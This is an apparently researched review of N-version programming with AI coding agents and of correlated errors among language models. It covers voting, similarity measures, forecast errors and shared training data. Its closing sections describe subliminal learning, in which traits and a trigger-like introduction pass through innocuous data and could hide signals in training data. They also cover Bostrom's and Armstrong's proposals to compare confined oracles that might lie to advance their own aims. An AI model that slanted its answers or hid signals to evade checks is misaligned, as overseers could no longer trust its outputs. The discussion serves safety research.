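The assumption of separate draws may fail as well. Suppose each of two designers has a 1% chance of planting a flaw that responds to a particular trigger. The chance that both designs contain the flaw is 1 in 10,000 if the two events are independent, but 1 in 100 if a single attacker always subverts both designers or neither. Data on ordinary failures can't be used to tell which case applies, because that depends on who had access to the designers.

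Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that probability has a place in security, which some specialists deny, and apply some of the lessons from reliability to problems such as detecting intruders. Let x be a method of attack, and θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) the chances that two detection programs miss it. If some attacks are hard for both programs to recognise, the programs will miss the same attacks more often than the product rule predicts, just as two flight-control programs fail on the same inputs. But attackers who learn which attacks get past both programs will use those more often, so the average over past attacks will understate the danger.

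## Whether programs written by different AI models fail together

N-version programming is still used in only a few high-risk fields, largely because writing several programs costs several times as much as writing one. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can write a program from a specification quickly and cheaply, so a customer can order dozens of versions and vary the model, the programming language or the instructions.

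An early project, *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), guarded against faulty compilers by having a language model rewrite existing C functions in different ways, in C or in Go. A program then tried to prove that each variant behaves exactly like the original, and the researchers discarded every variant for which the proof failed. From 30 functions they got 234 variants, of which 126 were still distinct after compilation. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect all the variants of a function in the same way, but a mistake in the original function remains in all of them because the check accepts only exact equivalents.

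### The missile task, given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, published in June 2026, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus started from a written specification instead. They gave Knight and Leveson's anti-missile task to *coding agents*, which are language models combined with software that lets them edit files, run programs and correct their own work. They used 23 models across five such software packages, including Claude Code and Codex. Each model had to write one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, which made 69 combinations of model and language.

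The agents received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers with limited precision, but no advice on method. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on the experiment, points out that the agents had no chance to repair the rejected programs.

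The researchers ran the 48 admitted versions on the same 1,000,000 random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's. Twenty-seven versions never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. On 429 inputs, two or more versions failed. Knight and Leveson's calculation gives an expected 115.36 such inputs if failures are independent, so z = 29.20.

The 429 observed coincident failures are 3.7 times the 115 expected by chance, compared with about ten times in 1986, but the comparison is misleading. A version that fails often should often fail together with others by chance, and the worst version alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected. Without it, the expected number falls to about 31 while the observed number stays at 429, about 14 times as many.

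The researchers also calculated a correlation for each pair of versions. It is 1 if both fail on exactly the same inputs, near 0 if their failures overlap little, and undefined if either never fails. Among pairs with a defined correlation, 55% of those from different agent packages (87 of 158) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same package (34 of 52). Changing the language made a similarly small difference. The share was 55% for pairs in different languages (81 of 146) and 63% for pairs in the same language (40 of 64, inferred from the published figures).

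Nearly all of this overlap came from one group of versions. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions all failing on the same 419 inputs, and two others failing together on the remaining 10.

### The circle through three points

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. One of the task's 15 conditions is true if there are three radar points, a set distance apart in the sequence, that cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. Another condition combines this test with a similar one. To decide whether three points fit, a program needs the *minimum enclosing circle*, the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions calculated the *circumcircle* instead, the circle that passes through all three.

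The smallest circle that contains three points is their circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three, if every angle of the triangle is 90 degrees or less. If one angle is larger, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5 around the midpoint of the longest side, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

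This fault caused failures on only about 1 input in 2,400. A likely reason is that another group of points often makes the condition true anyway, which is the error masking that Bishop described. A set of 200 random acceptance tests has only about an 8% chance of exposing the fault.

The paper's abstract attributes many of the coincident failures to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous". The paper's fault analysis gives much more support for "hard" than for "ambiguous". The question of whether three points fit inside a circle is clear, but the agents used the wrong formula to answer it.

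The researchers did find an ambiguity elsewhere, in two conditions about angles. A program can test either the angle inside a bend or the angle that completes the full turn. The results agree in exact arithmetic but sometimes differ under the limited-precision comparison. Versions written with Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because they tested one angle and the reference program tested the other. A customer who notices such an ambiguity can rewrite the sentence before work starts. Rewriting helps much less with the circle fault, because the sentence describing that condition was already clear.

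### What voting removed and what it left

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus calculated the majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group of three. Of the groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions.

Voting was very effective against faults that only one version had. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, but the other two members of its group outvoted it on most of those inputs, and no group failed more than 419 times. Those 419 failures come from the circle fault, which voting doesn't correct when at least two of the three versions have it. If versions with the same failure rates had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs.

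*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* calls this the strongest evidence to date that the method is a useful engineering strategy. The gain is real, but it is a factor of three, compared with a factor of 19 from voting among the student programs of 1986. The choice of designer could matter more than the vote, since none of the 11 admitted Codex versions failed, though a customer could hardly have known that in advance.

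Comparing outputs works better than voting here, because one version without the circle fault is enough to trigger an alarm. A group of three gives no warning only if all three versions have the fault. With 18 faulty versions, that happens in 816 of the 17,296 possible groups, or about 5%. For pairs, it happens in 153 of 1,128, or about 14%. These figures assume that the faulty versions give the same wrong outputs on the 419 inputs, which is likely because every output is a yes or a no.

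### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single task can't show how common such shared faults are. In July 2026 Nogueira and colleagues reported a study of twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three prompting styles: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, as a customer would reject a version that failed acceptance tests.

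To measure how far two programs fail on the same tests, they calculated an overlap score. Suppose there are T tests, program i fails F_i of them, program j fails F_j, and both fail O of them. If each program's failures fell on the tests at random, the expected number of shared failures would be

E = F_i × F_j / T.

The score is the difference between the observed and expected numbers, in standard deviations:

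Z = (O − E) / √(F_i F_j (T − F_i)(T − F_j) / (T²(T − 1))).

Suppose two programs each fail four of ten tests. By chance they would share 1.6 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If they fail the same four tests, the score is (4 − 1.6)/0.8 = 3. If they share two failures, the score is 0.5, and if they share none, it is −2. The formula accounts for how many tests each program fails, so two programs don't get a high score just because both fail often.

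On ordinary tests the average score was 2.04, and in about 66% of pairs the failures overlapped significantly more than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the average rose to 3.39 and the share of pairs to about 72%. The score rose partly because each problem had more edge cases (about 21 on average) than ordinary tests (ten). Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.5 for 21.

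Nogueira and colleagues then calculated how much voting gained. They took the vote separately on each test, so a group solves a problem if, on every test, more than half of its programs are right. Three programs that each fail a different test still solve the problem together. *Redundancy effectiveness* is the improvement that voting achieved, divided by the improvement it would have achieved if failures were independent:

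effectiveness = (solved by vote − solved by one program) / (solved if independent − solved by one program).

If single programs solve 80% of the problems and the vote solves 86%, the vote gains 6 percentage points. It would have solved 95%, a gain of 15 points, if the programs had failed independently, so the effectiveness is 6/15, or 0.4.

In the experiment, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so voting achieved less than half of the possible gain, and two more programs hardly improved it. It depended strongly on how the group was made up:

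| Programs in the group | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompting styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped somewhat, and changing the prompt hardly helped. Some pairs of models were much better than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap score, 0.80, and reached an effectiveness of 0.69 with five programs. With one pair of weak models, a vote among five programs was less reliable than a single program.

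No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. In one problem, a program must determine from the positions of values on a grid whether they are connected. The 34 faulty programs for this problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. Programs can therefore share a misconception even when their overlap score is low. A shared misconception is less harmful to a comparison of outputs when the programs fail on different inputs, because their outputs then disagree.

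In another problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs because they calculated the answer step by step instead of using a single formula. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none. This may be why the strong models' failures overlapped less with those of the other models. Programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

### How far the two studies agree

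Both studies reject independence and find that voting helps somewhat, but they can detect different kinds of fault. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used a million inputs, enough to find a fault that causes failures on 1 input in 2,400. Nogueira and colleagues had about 30 tests per problem and would usually have missed a fault that rare, but they covered 224 problems, whereas the circle fault comes from a single task that was already known to cause trouble. The missile study also has only one program per combination, so it can't show how much the result would change if the same agents tried again.

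The missile study ran models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in agents that could test their own work, while Nogueira and colleagues used older or smaller models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini, and left out the largest systems, partly because of cost. Nogueira and colleagues also removed problems that had proved very easy or very hard for earlier AI programs, so their reliability figures don't describe programming in general.

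The models may have seen some of the contest problems in training. Nogueira and colleagues doubt that this explains the overlap in failures, because a memorised correct program doesn't fail. They think contest problems favour independent failures because the problems are short and clearly specified. That is plausible for failures caused by misunderstanding the specification, but larger programs might also leave more room for different designs.

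### Pairing AI programs with human ones

The largest gains so far come from pairing an AI program with one written by a person. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write programs for three small contest tasks that people had written thousands of programs for before AI models could write code. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed, and measured the gain by dividing the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs. To compare groups at equal reliability, they removed the worst programs until the average failure rate reached a chosen level.

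If programs failed independently, a pair that each fail once in 10,000 tests would be 10,000 times as reliable as a single program. In a task about a number sequence, pairs were 168 times as reliable when humans wrote both programs, 3,345 times when AI wrote both, and 6,342 times when a human wrote one and AI wrote the other.

Much of this is explained by the inputs that were hard for people. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, human programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial AI models about 2.5% of the time. Each test gives two numbers that mark the ends of a range, and the first is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 of the possible tests. Many of the human programmers probably overlooked this possibility. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts a large gain when, as here, the two methods have different hard inputs.

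The results for the other two tasks are less encouraging. In one, when single programs failed once in 100,000 tests, pairing a human program with an AI program improved reliability by a factor of 407, compared with 212 for two human programs and 119 for two AI programs. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been 100,000. In the other task, human pairs did better than AI pairs at the same failure rate, and the AI programs often failed on nearly every test, perhaps because they formatted the output wrongly. The human programs were written before AI assistants, so programs people write today may have more in common with those of AI models.

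Almeida and colleagues found a much larger benefit from changing the programming language than the other two studies did. In the number-sequence task, with single programs that fail once in 20,000 tests, pairing an AI program in C++ with one in Java improved reliability by a factor of 44,378, more than twice the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. But they warn that at such low failure rates few faulty programs remain, so a single type of fault can dominate the result. The factor is very large if the last faults in the C++ and Java programs happen to differ, but small if they are the same, as with the circle fault.

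They also varied the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. A higher temperature made AI programs fail together less often in two of the tasks, but it also made more of them useless. In one task, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 to 1,964. The higher temperature made no difference to how well AI programs complemented human ones.

### Where shared faults may come from

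Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, since many models learn from the same public code. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) tested whether code models reproduce bugs from their training data. The models wrote the faulty version of a line considerably more often than the corrected one, even though the data contained more corrections than bugs overall. Two companies that have no contact but train on the same code could therefore produce models that repeat the same mistake.

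Programs written by different models also tend to share security weaknesses. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation programs and found only three vulnerabilities that were unique to one model. For example, all three models wrote email programs that let an attacker insert commands through the message template. These flaws are accidental, but an attacker who finds one can probably use it against the other versions too.

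*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that different models, and even different sizes of the same model, tend to produce different types of bug on the same task, and that these bugs often resemble common human errors. This fits the results of the voting experiments, in which the failures of different models overlapped less than those of copies of one model, but still far more than chance predicts.

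### Disagreement as a warning

A collection of programs from several models often contains a correct one that a vote would reject. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, combined ten small open models. With perfect selection among their programs, the group would have solved up to 83% more problems than its best member. But choosing the programs that most resembled the others favoured common wrong answers, which the researchers call the "popularity trap". Keeping dissimilar programs instead achieved up to 95% of what perfect selection would. The study compared the text and structure of the programs, whereas an N-version system compares outputs, but either method can select a common mistake.

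Some developers therefore use a second version only to flag possible problems. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used AI models to translate software. The developers had accepted a wrong translation and noticed the error only when they tried a second model to save money and it gave a different result. The paper treats disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking and agreement as weak evidence that the program is right. In *Jas* (2026), which compares five AI-assisted versions of one application, a difference can also show that the specification allows two readings.

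*RENESIS* (2026) has an AI system port a reference program and requires the two programs' outputs to match bit for bit. After both versions had agreed on every test used in development, the developers found one discrepancy on test cases they had held back. To catch mistakes that both versions share, they rely on separate checks that don't compare the two.

Another AI system could do such checks, but it may also share some of the designer's mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an agent that misreads a specification will write tests that confirm the misreading. A second agent can pick up the same error from the first one's code or notes. Even if it never sees them, it may still make the same error if both agents run on the same model. The paper leaves open whether the second agent needs to run on a different model.

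Reviews by different models may not differ much. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, asked coding agents using several leading models to find the bugs in 20 software projects, and compared their reports with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed over 18 months. Each agent found fewer than 21% of those bugs. The agents reported similar kinds of bugs, which differed substantially from the kinds the maintainers had fixed.

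## Wrong answers shared by separately trained AI models

Nogueira and colleagues recorded whether two programs failed the same test, but not whether their wrong outputs matched. Such matches are easy to count on multiple-choice questions, and public leaderboards hold millions of answers from models trained by different companies.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

How often two models agree is a poor measure of shared error, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time, independently, both are right on 81% of questions. Researchers therefore often take only the questions that both models get wrong and calculate how often the wrong answers match.

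A question with four options has three wrong ones. If two models both answer wrongly, choose independently, and are equally likely to pick any of the three, their answers match one time in three.

Wrong options are seldom equally tempting in real questions. Suppose a question asks for the hottest planet and offers Mercury, Venus, Mars and Neptune. The answer is Venus, but most people who get it wrong probably choose Mercury, because it is closest to the sun. Two strangers who both got it wrong would therefore give the same answer far more often than one time in three, the rate if all three wrong options were equally likely. Two failing programs also match more often when one wrong output is more likely than the others.

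Models also choose some answer letters more often than others, regardless of content. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gave GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 48 questions with correct answers spread evenly across A, B, C and D. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, and still avoided it after Ding shuffled the options. If two models never choose D, and D is one of the wrong options, only two wrong answers remain, so when both models are wrong they would match half the time by chance.

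Someone who compares two models' answers to catch errors needs to know how often their wrong answers match, without adjusting for a baseline, because a match hides the error whatever caused the match. A baseline helps show whether two particular models resemble each other more than any two models would, and so whether a different second model would help.

### Results from more than 350 models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The one run by the model-sharing site HuggingFace had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042.

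When two models both answered a question wrong on Helm, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random agreement is lower on HuggingFace because more than 80% of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on HuggingFace agreed more often than random choice would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

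Tempting wrong options alone could produce averages this high. If three quarters of all wrong answers to each Helm question fell on one option and the rest split evenly between the other two, unrelated models would match 59% of the time. But this would not explain why some pairs match much more often than others. Kim and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its match rate, with the other features held fixed.

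| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same basic architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row is the sum of three published coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the two together. On Helm, choosing two accurate models raised the rate of matching about six times as much as choosing two from the same developer. Models of similar size also matched more often. The measured features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on HuggingFace and 61% on Helm.

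In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. These errors were strongly correlated too, and more strongly between accurate models. Sharing a developer made no clear difference.

The researchers then simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these shared rejections are presumably correct, because some applicants suit the job badly, but the result shows that 20 separate choices of model can bring little variety.

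### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions, including those that only one model gets wrong. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

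For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, answering questions with n options, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option, assuming they are equally likely to choose any wrong option. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

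Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If both are right on 60% of the questions, both are wrong on 20%, and their wrong answers match on three fifths of that 20%, they agree on 60% + 12% = 72% of the questions. CAPA is then (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42.

In this example, both models are wrong on 20% of questions, compared with the 9% expected if their errors were independent. When both are wrong, their answers match 60% of the time instead of 33%. CAPA combines the two effects, so the score would still be 0.31 if the wrong answers matched only a third of the time. The score therefore rises when some questions are harder than others, as coincident failures do in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

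The full measure uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, when these are available. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly the same. Observed agreement is then the chance that an answer drawn from one model's probabilities matches an answer drawn from the other's.

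Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. On two large sets of questions, models in the more accurate groups were more similar, as measured by CAPA. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so they do not think difficulty explains the trend.

They also found that similarity between models distorts the grades they give each other. In one test, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged written answers without seeing the correct answers. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against known answers, the smaller Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after an adjustment for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that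 a judge whose own answer is C will mark another model's C as correct and a correct B as wrong.

### Baselines that allow for tempting answers

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* takes its baseline from other models' mistakes instead. It covers 38 models (703 pairs) on ten question sets. Each model answered every question five times, so each pair has 25 combinations of answers per question.

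The study takes the combinations in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, the expected share is

p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h,

where the fraction is the chance that both are wrong when at least one is, and h is the average chance that two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. The score is then calculated from the observed and expected shares in the same way as CAPA.

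In the example above, at least one model is wrong on 40% of the questions and both give the same wrong answer on 12%, so the observed share is 0.30. If h is 0.6, other models' wrong answers match as often as this pair's. The expected share is then 0.09/0.51 × 0.6 ≈ 0.11, and the score is about 0.22. The score is still positive because the two models fail on the same questions more often than the product rule predicts.

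The researchers also looked for a way to predict which models will fail together without giving them test questions. The models first wrote 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The researchers then measured how much extra space they saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. Compression shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so it saves more space when the two models write in similar patterns. The researchers repeated the measurement on scrambled text to remove the part of the saving that came from how often each character appears.

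The fifth of model pairs with the least similar writing had an average shared-failure score of 0.086, compared with 0.167 for the fifth with the most similar writing. Grouping pairs by a standard measure of similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.139 and 0.141). After adjustment for accuracy and meaning, less similar writing was associated with fewer shared failures on all ten question sets, though the association was clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. Someone could use the method to choose a second model without knowing how its developer trained it. However, the study did not test whether models chosen this way catch more of each other's errors, and even the least similar pairs shared more failures than the baseline predicts.

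Ding examined how reliably agreement indicates a correct answer. In the main experiment, 53 people on a graduate course asked models of the GPT-4.1 family the same hard questions 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. A model's agreement with itself was a weak sign of correctness. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

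A smaller check compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of these questions:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The last column shows the results of shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves the model's preference for certain letters. Even with that preference preserved, the results are close to one in three. Shuffling removes the effect of tempting wrong options in particular questions, so those options may account for some of the excess. For Opus 4.7, the excess was not statistically significant.

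GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions. Ten of the answers it shared with Haiku were wrong, and so were ten of those it shared with Sonnet, which is at least a third in each case. The sample is small, and Ding suspects that a few of the official answers are mistaken.

### Forecasting errors

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) reports an even stronger correlation between models' forecast errors. Spiro compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A forecast's error is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77.

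The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Without the 27% of questions that looked most affected, the average was 0.78. Spiro contrasts these figures with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

However, both errors are measured against the same outcome, so they would be correlated even if the forecasters had nothing in common. Suppose every event has a 30% chance of happening, and two people each toss their own coin for every event to decide whether to forecast 10% or 50%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but both are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't.

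The variance of the outcomes is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the variance of each person's forecasts is 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84,

which is higher than the models' 0.77.

Spiro took the human range from earlier work by Mannes and colleagues, not from people forecasting these 568 events. A fair comparison would need individual human forecasts for the same questions, with errors calculated the same way. Kim and colleagues' analysis of résumé ratings has a similar weakness, because it subtracts the same human rating from both models' ratings.

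When two models forecast the same event, the difference between their errors equals the difference between their forecasts. Spiro's published accuracy scores, average errors and correlations imply that two models' forecasts typically differed by about 25 to 30 percentage points (root mean square), which is a wide gap for models that are supposed to act as a single forecaster.

The models' average forecasts provide better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. Over 568 unrelated events, luck would typically account for only about two points. The correlation does not reflect this error, because adding a constant to every forecast leaves a correlation unchanged. Averaging the three models' forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

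### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both find that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Nogueira et al. report the reverse for code, where the failures of strong models overlapped less with those of other models. Differences in what the studies compared could explain much of the conflict.

Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, whereas the code study's finding comes from comparing a strong model with all the others, many of them much weaker. The least similar pair in the code study was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of the programs that passed the basic tests, 80% of GPT-OSS's were fully correct, compared with 45% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Strong models could differ from weak ones and still resemble each other.

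The code study's overlap score also tends to be lower when one program fails more often than the other. Suppose a strong program fails one of ten tests, and a weak one fails five, including that one. The weak program shares every failure of the strong one, but the score is only 1, compared with 3 for identical failures. Despite the low score, someone using the weak program to check the strong one would never get a correct answer from it on a test the strong one fails.

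Kim and colleagues' measure has a different limitation, since it ignores how often both models are wrong. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on the same 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on the same 5% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those. The strong pair scores as more alike, but it gives the same wrong answer on only 4% of all questions, compared with 10% for the weak pair, so comparing the strong pair's answers misses fewer errors.

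Mistakes in the official answers can also make accurate models seem to share errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 20 of which have the wrong official answer, and models err independently, choosing evenly among the incorrect options. Two models that each choose the truly correct answer half the time will give the same answer on 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that choose it 95% of the time, the figure is 87%, because most of their answers to those questions are actually correct. This effect probably explains only part of the trend in 2025, when accuracies were often far below 95%, but it will matter more as models improve.

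The tasks also differ. A multiple-choice question lists only a few wrong answers, and if accurate models still get it wrong, one of those answers may well be especially plausible. A programming task doesn't list any wrong answers, and the strongest models in the code study avoided some simple mistakes that several weaker models made.

Goel and colleagues' comparison is the closest match for someone choosing two strong models from different developers. It gives reason to expect that the two will share more mistakes than their accuracy alone would suggest. It does not show that two strong models are a worse choice than two weak ones, because strong models also make fewer mistakes.

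### Where shared errors may come from

Developers train large models on much of the same public internet text, so the models may pick up the same misconceptions, just as code models pick up the same bugs. Spiro found some support for this in the human forecasts. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community's forecasts were too high or too low on similar topics to the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.87), which is consistent with the models having picked up human biases. But the comparison covers only five topics and again measures both sets of errors against the same outcomes.

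A model can also learn mistakes directly from another model if a developer trains it on the other's answers. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer partly for this reason, but developers can also train on answers from other companies' models. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A customer who chose these models because they came from different companies would have gained almost no protection against shared errors.

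Shared methods may be another cause. Models with the same basic architecture matched more often on HuggingFace. Almost all current language models use a form of the transformer, a design that relates each word to the other words in a text. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to another design, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make mistakes more varied.

After the initial training, developers usually train models further to follow instructions, often using ratings from people who compare answers. If raters at different companies reward the same confident tone or share the same mistaken belief, the companies' models may become more alike. Spiro suggests this as one explanation for the similar forecasts. In Goel and colleagues' data, the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among instruction-trained models, which fits the idea but could equally come from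 similar training examples. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect. Goel and colleagues say that how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable is an open problem.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting the data one model supplies to another may not reveal what the second model learns from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and separators, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes answered "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, although nothing in its training data mentioned animals. The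 team called this *subliminal learning*.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition had to be the right size, which varied by animal, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

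The effect also depended on the text that came before the question. Before one Qwen model was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. Afterward, it did so in 50% of answers if the conversation opened with the same standard introduction as in training, but in only 13% without an introduction. The introduction worked much like the trigger of a planted flaw, and Nief and colleagues warn that someone might exploit the effect to hide signals in training data.

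Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover those cases.

In the Qwen experiments, the student started as a copy of the teacher without the instruction to love an animal, so they give no evidence that a trait would pass this way between oracles trained from different starting weights. They are more relevant to a laboratory that makes a second oracle by copying its first and training the copy on the original's answers. The copy might acquire a known bias even if the laboratory removed every answer that mentioned it.

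## Comparing agent designs from separately trained oracles

Proposals to consult several oracles are older than today's language models, and are mostly about lying rather than shared mistakes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an oracle far more capable than people that might slant its answers to advance its own aims. To reduce this risk slightly, Bostrom suggests building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and keeping them from communicating. A simple program would compare their answers and show people only those on which all the oracles agreed.

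Bostrom reasons that oracles could depart from the truth in many ways and may not all favour the same one. But the truth is a *Schelling point*, a choice that people who can't communicate still expect each other to make. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both go to the information desk. If the oracles agree, that might therefore be a sign that their answer is true. Bostrom assumes that each oracle would work out that others exist, but thinks the builders could hide some details of how the others work.

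*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes nearly the same proposal, also with oracles that differ slightly. A lie succeeds only if every oracle tells the same one. Armstrong thinks this unlikely if the oracles are quite different, especially if they have different motivations and none knows what the others' are. But he also says such checks are probably too uncertain to rely on, and he expects more from work on the oracle's motivation. He refers readers to *Thinking inside the box*, his longer paper with Sandberg and Bostrom, for a fuller analysis of control methods.

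Tor Økland Barstad, who describes AI safety as a hobby interest, comes closer to comparing designs. His *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022) supposes that people have confined an AGI (artificial general intelligence, here an AI far more capable than they are) and don't know whether its aims match theirs. If they asked it for the source code of a safe successor, the answer would look equally convincing either way. Barstad would therefore ask for small programs that people can check. He would also have other AI systems, and people if possible, write each part of the code, then test whether the results agree.

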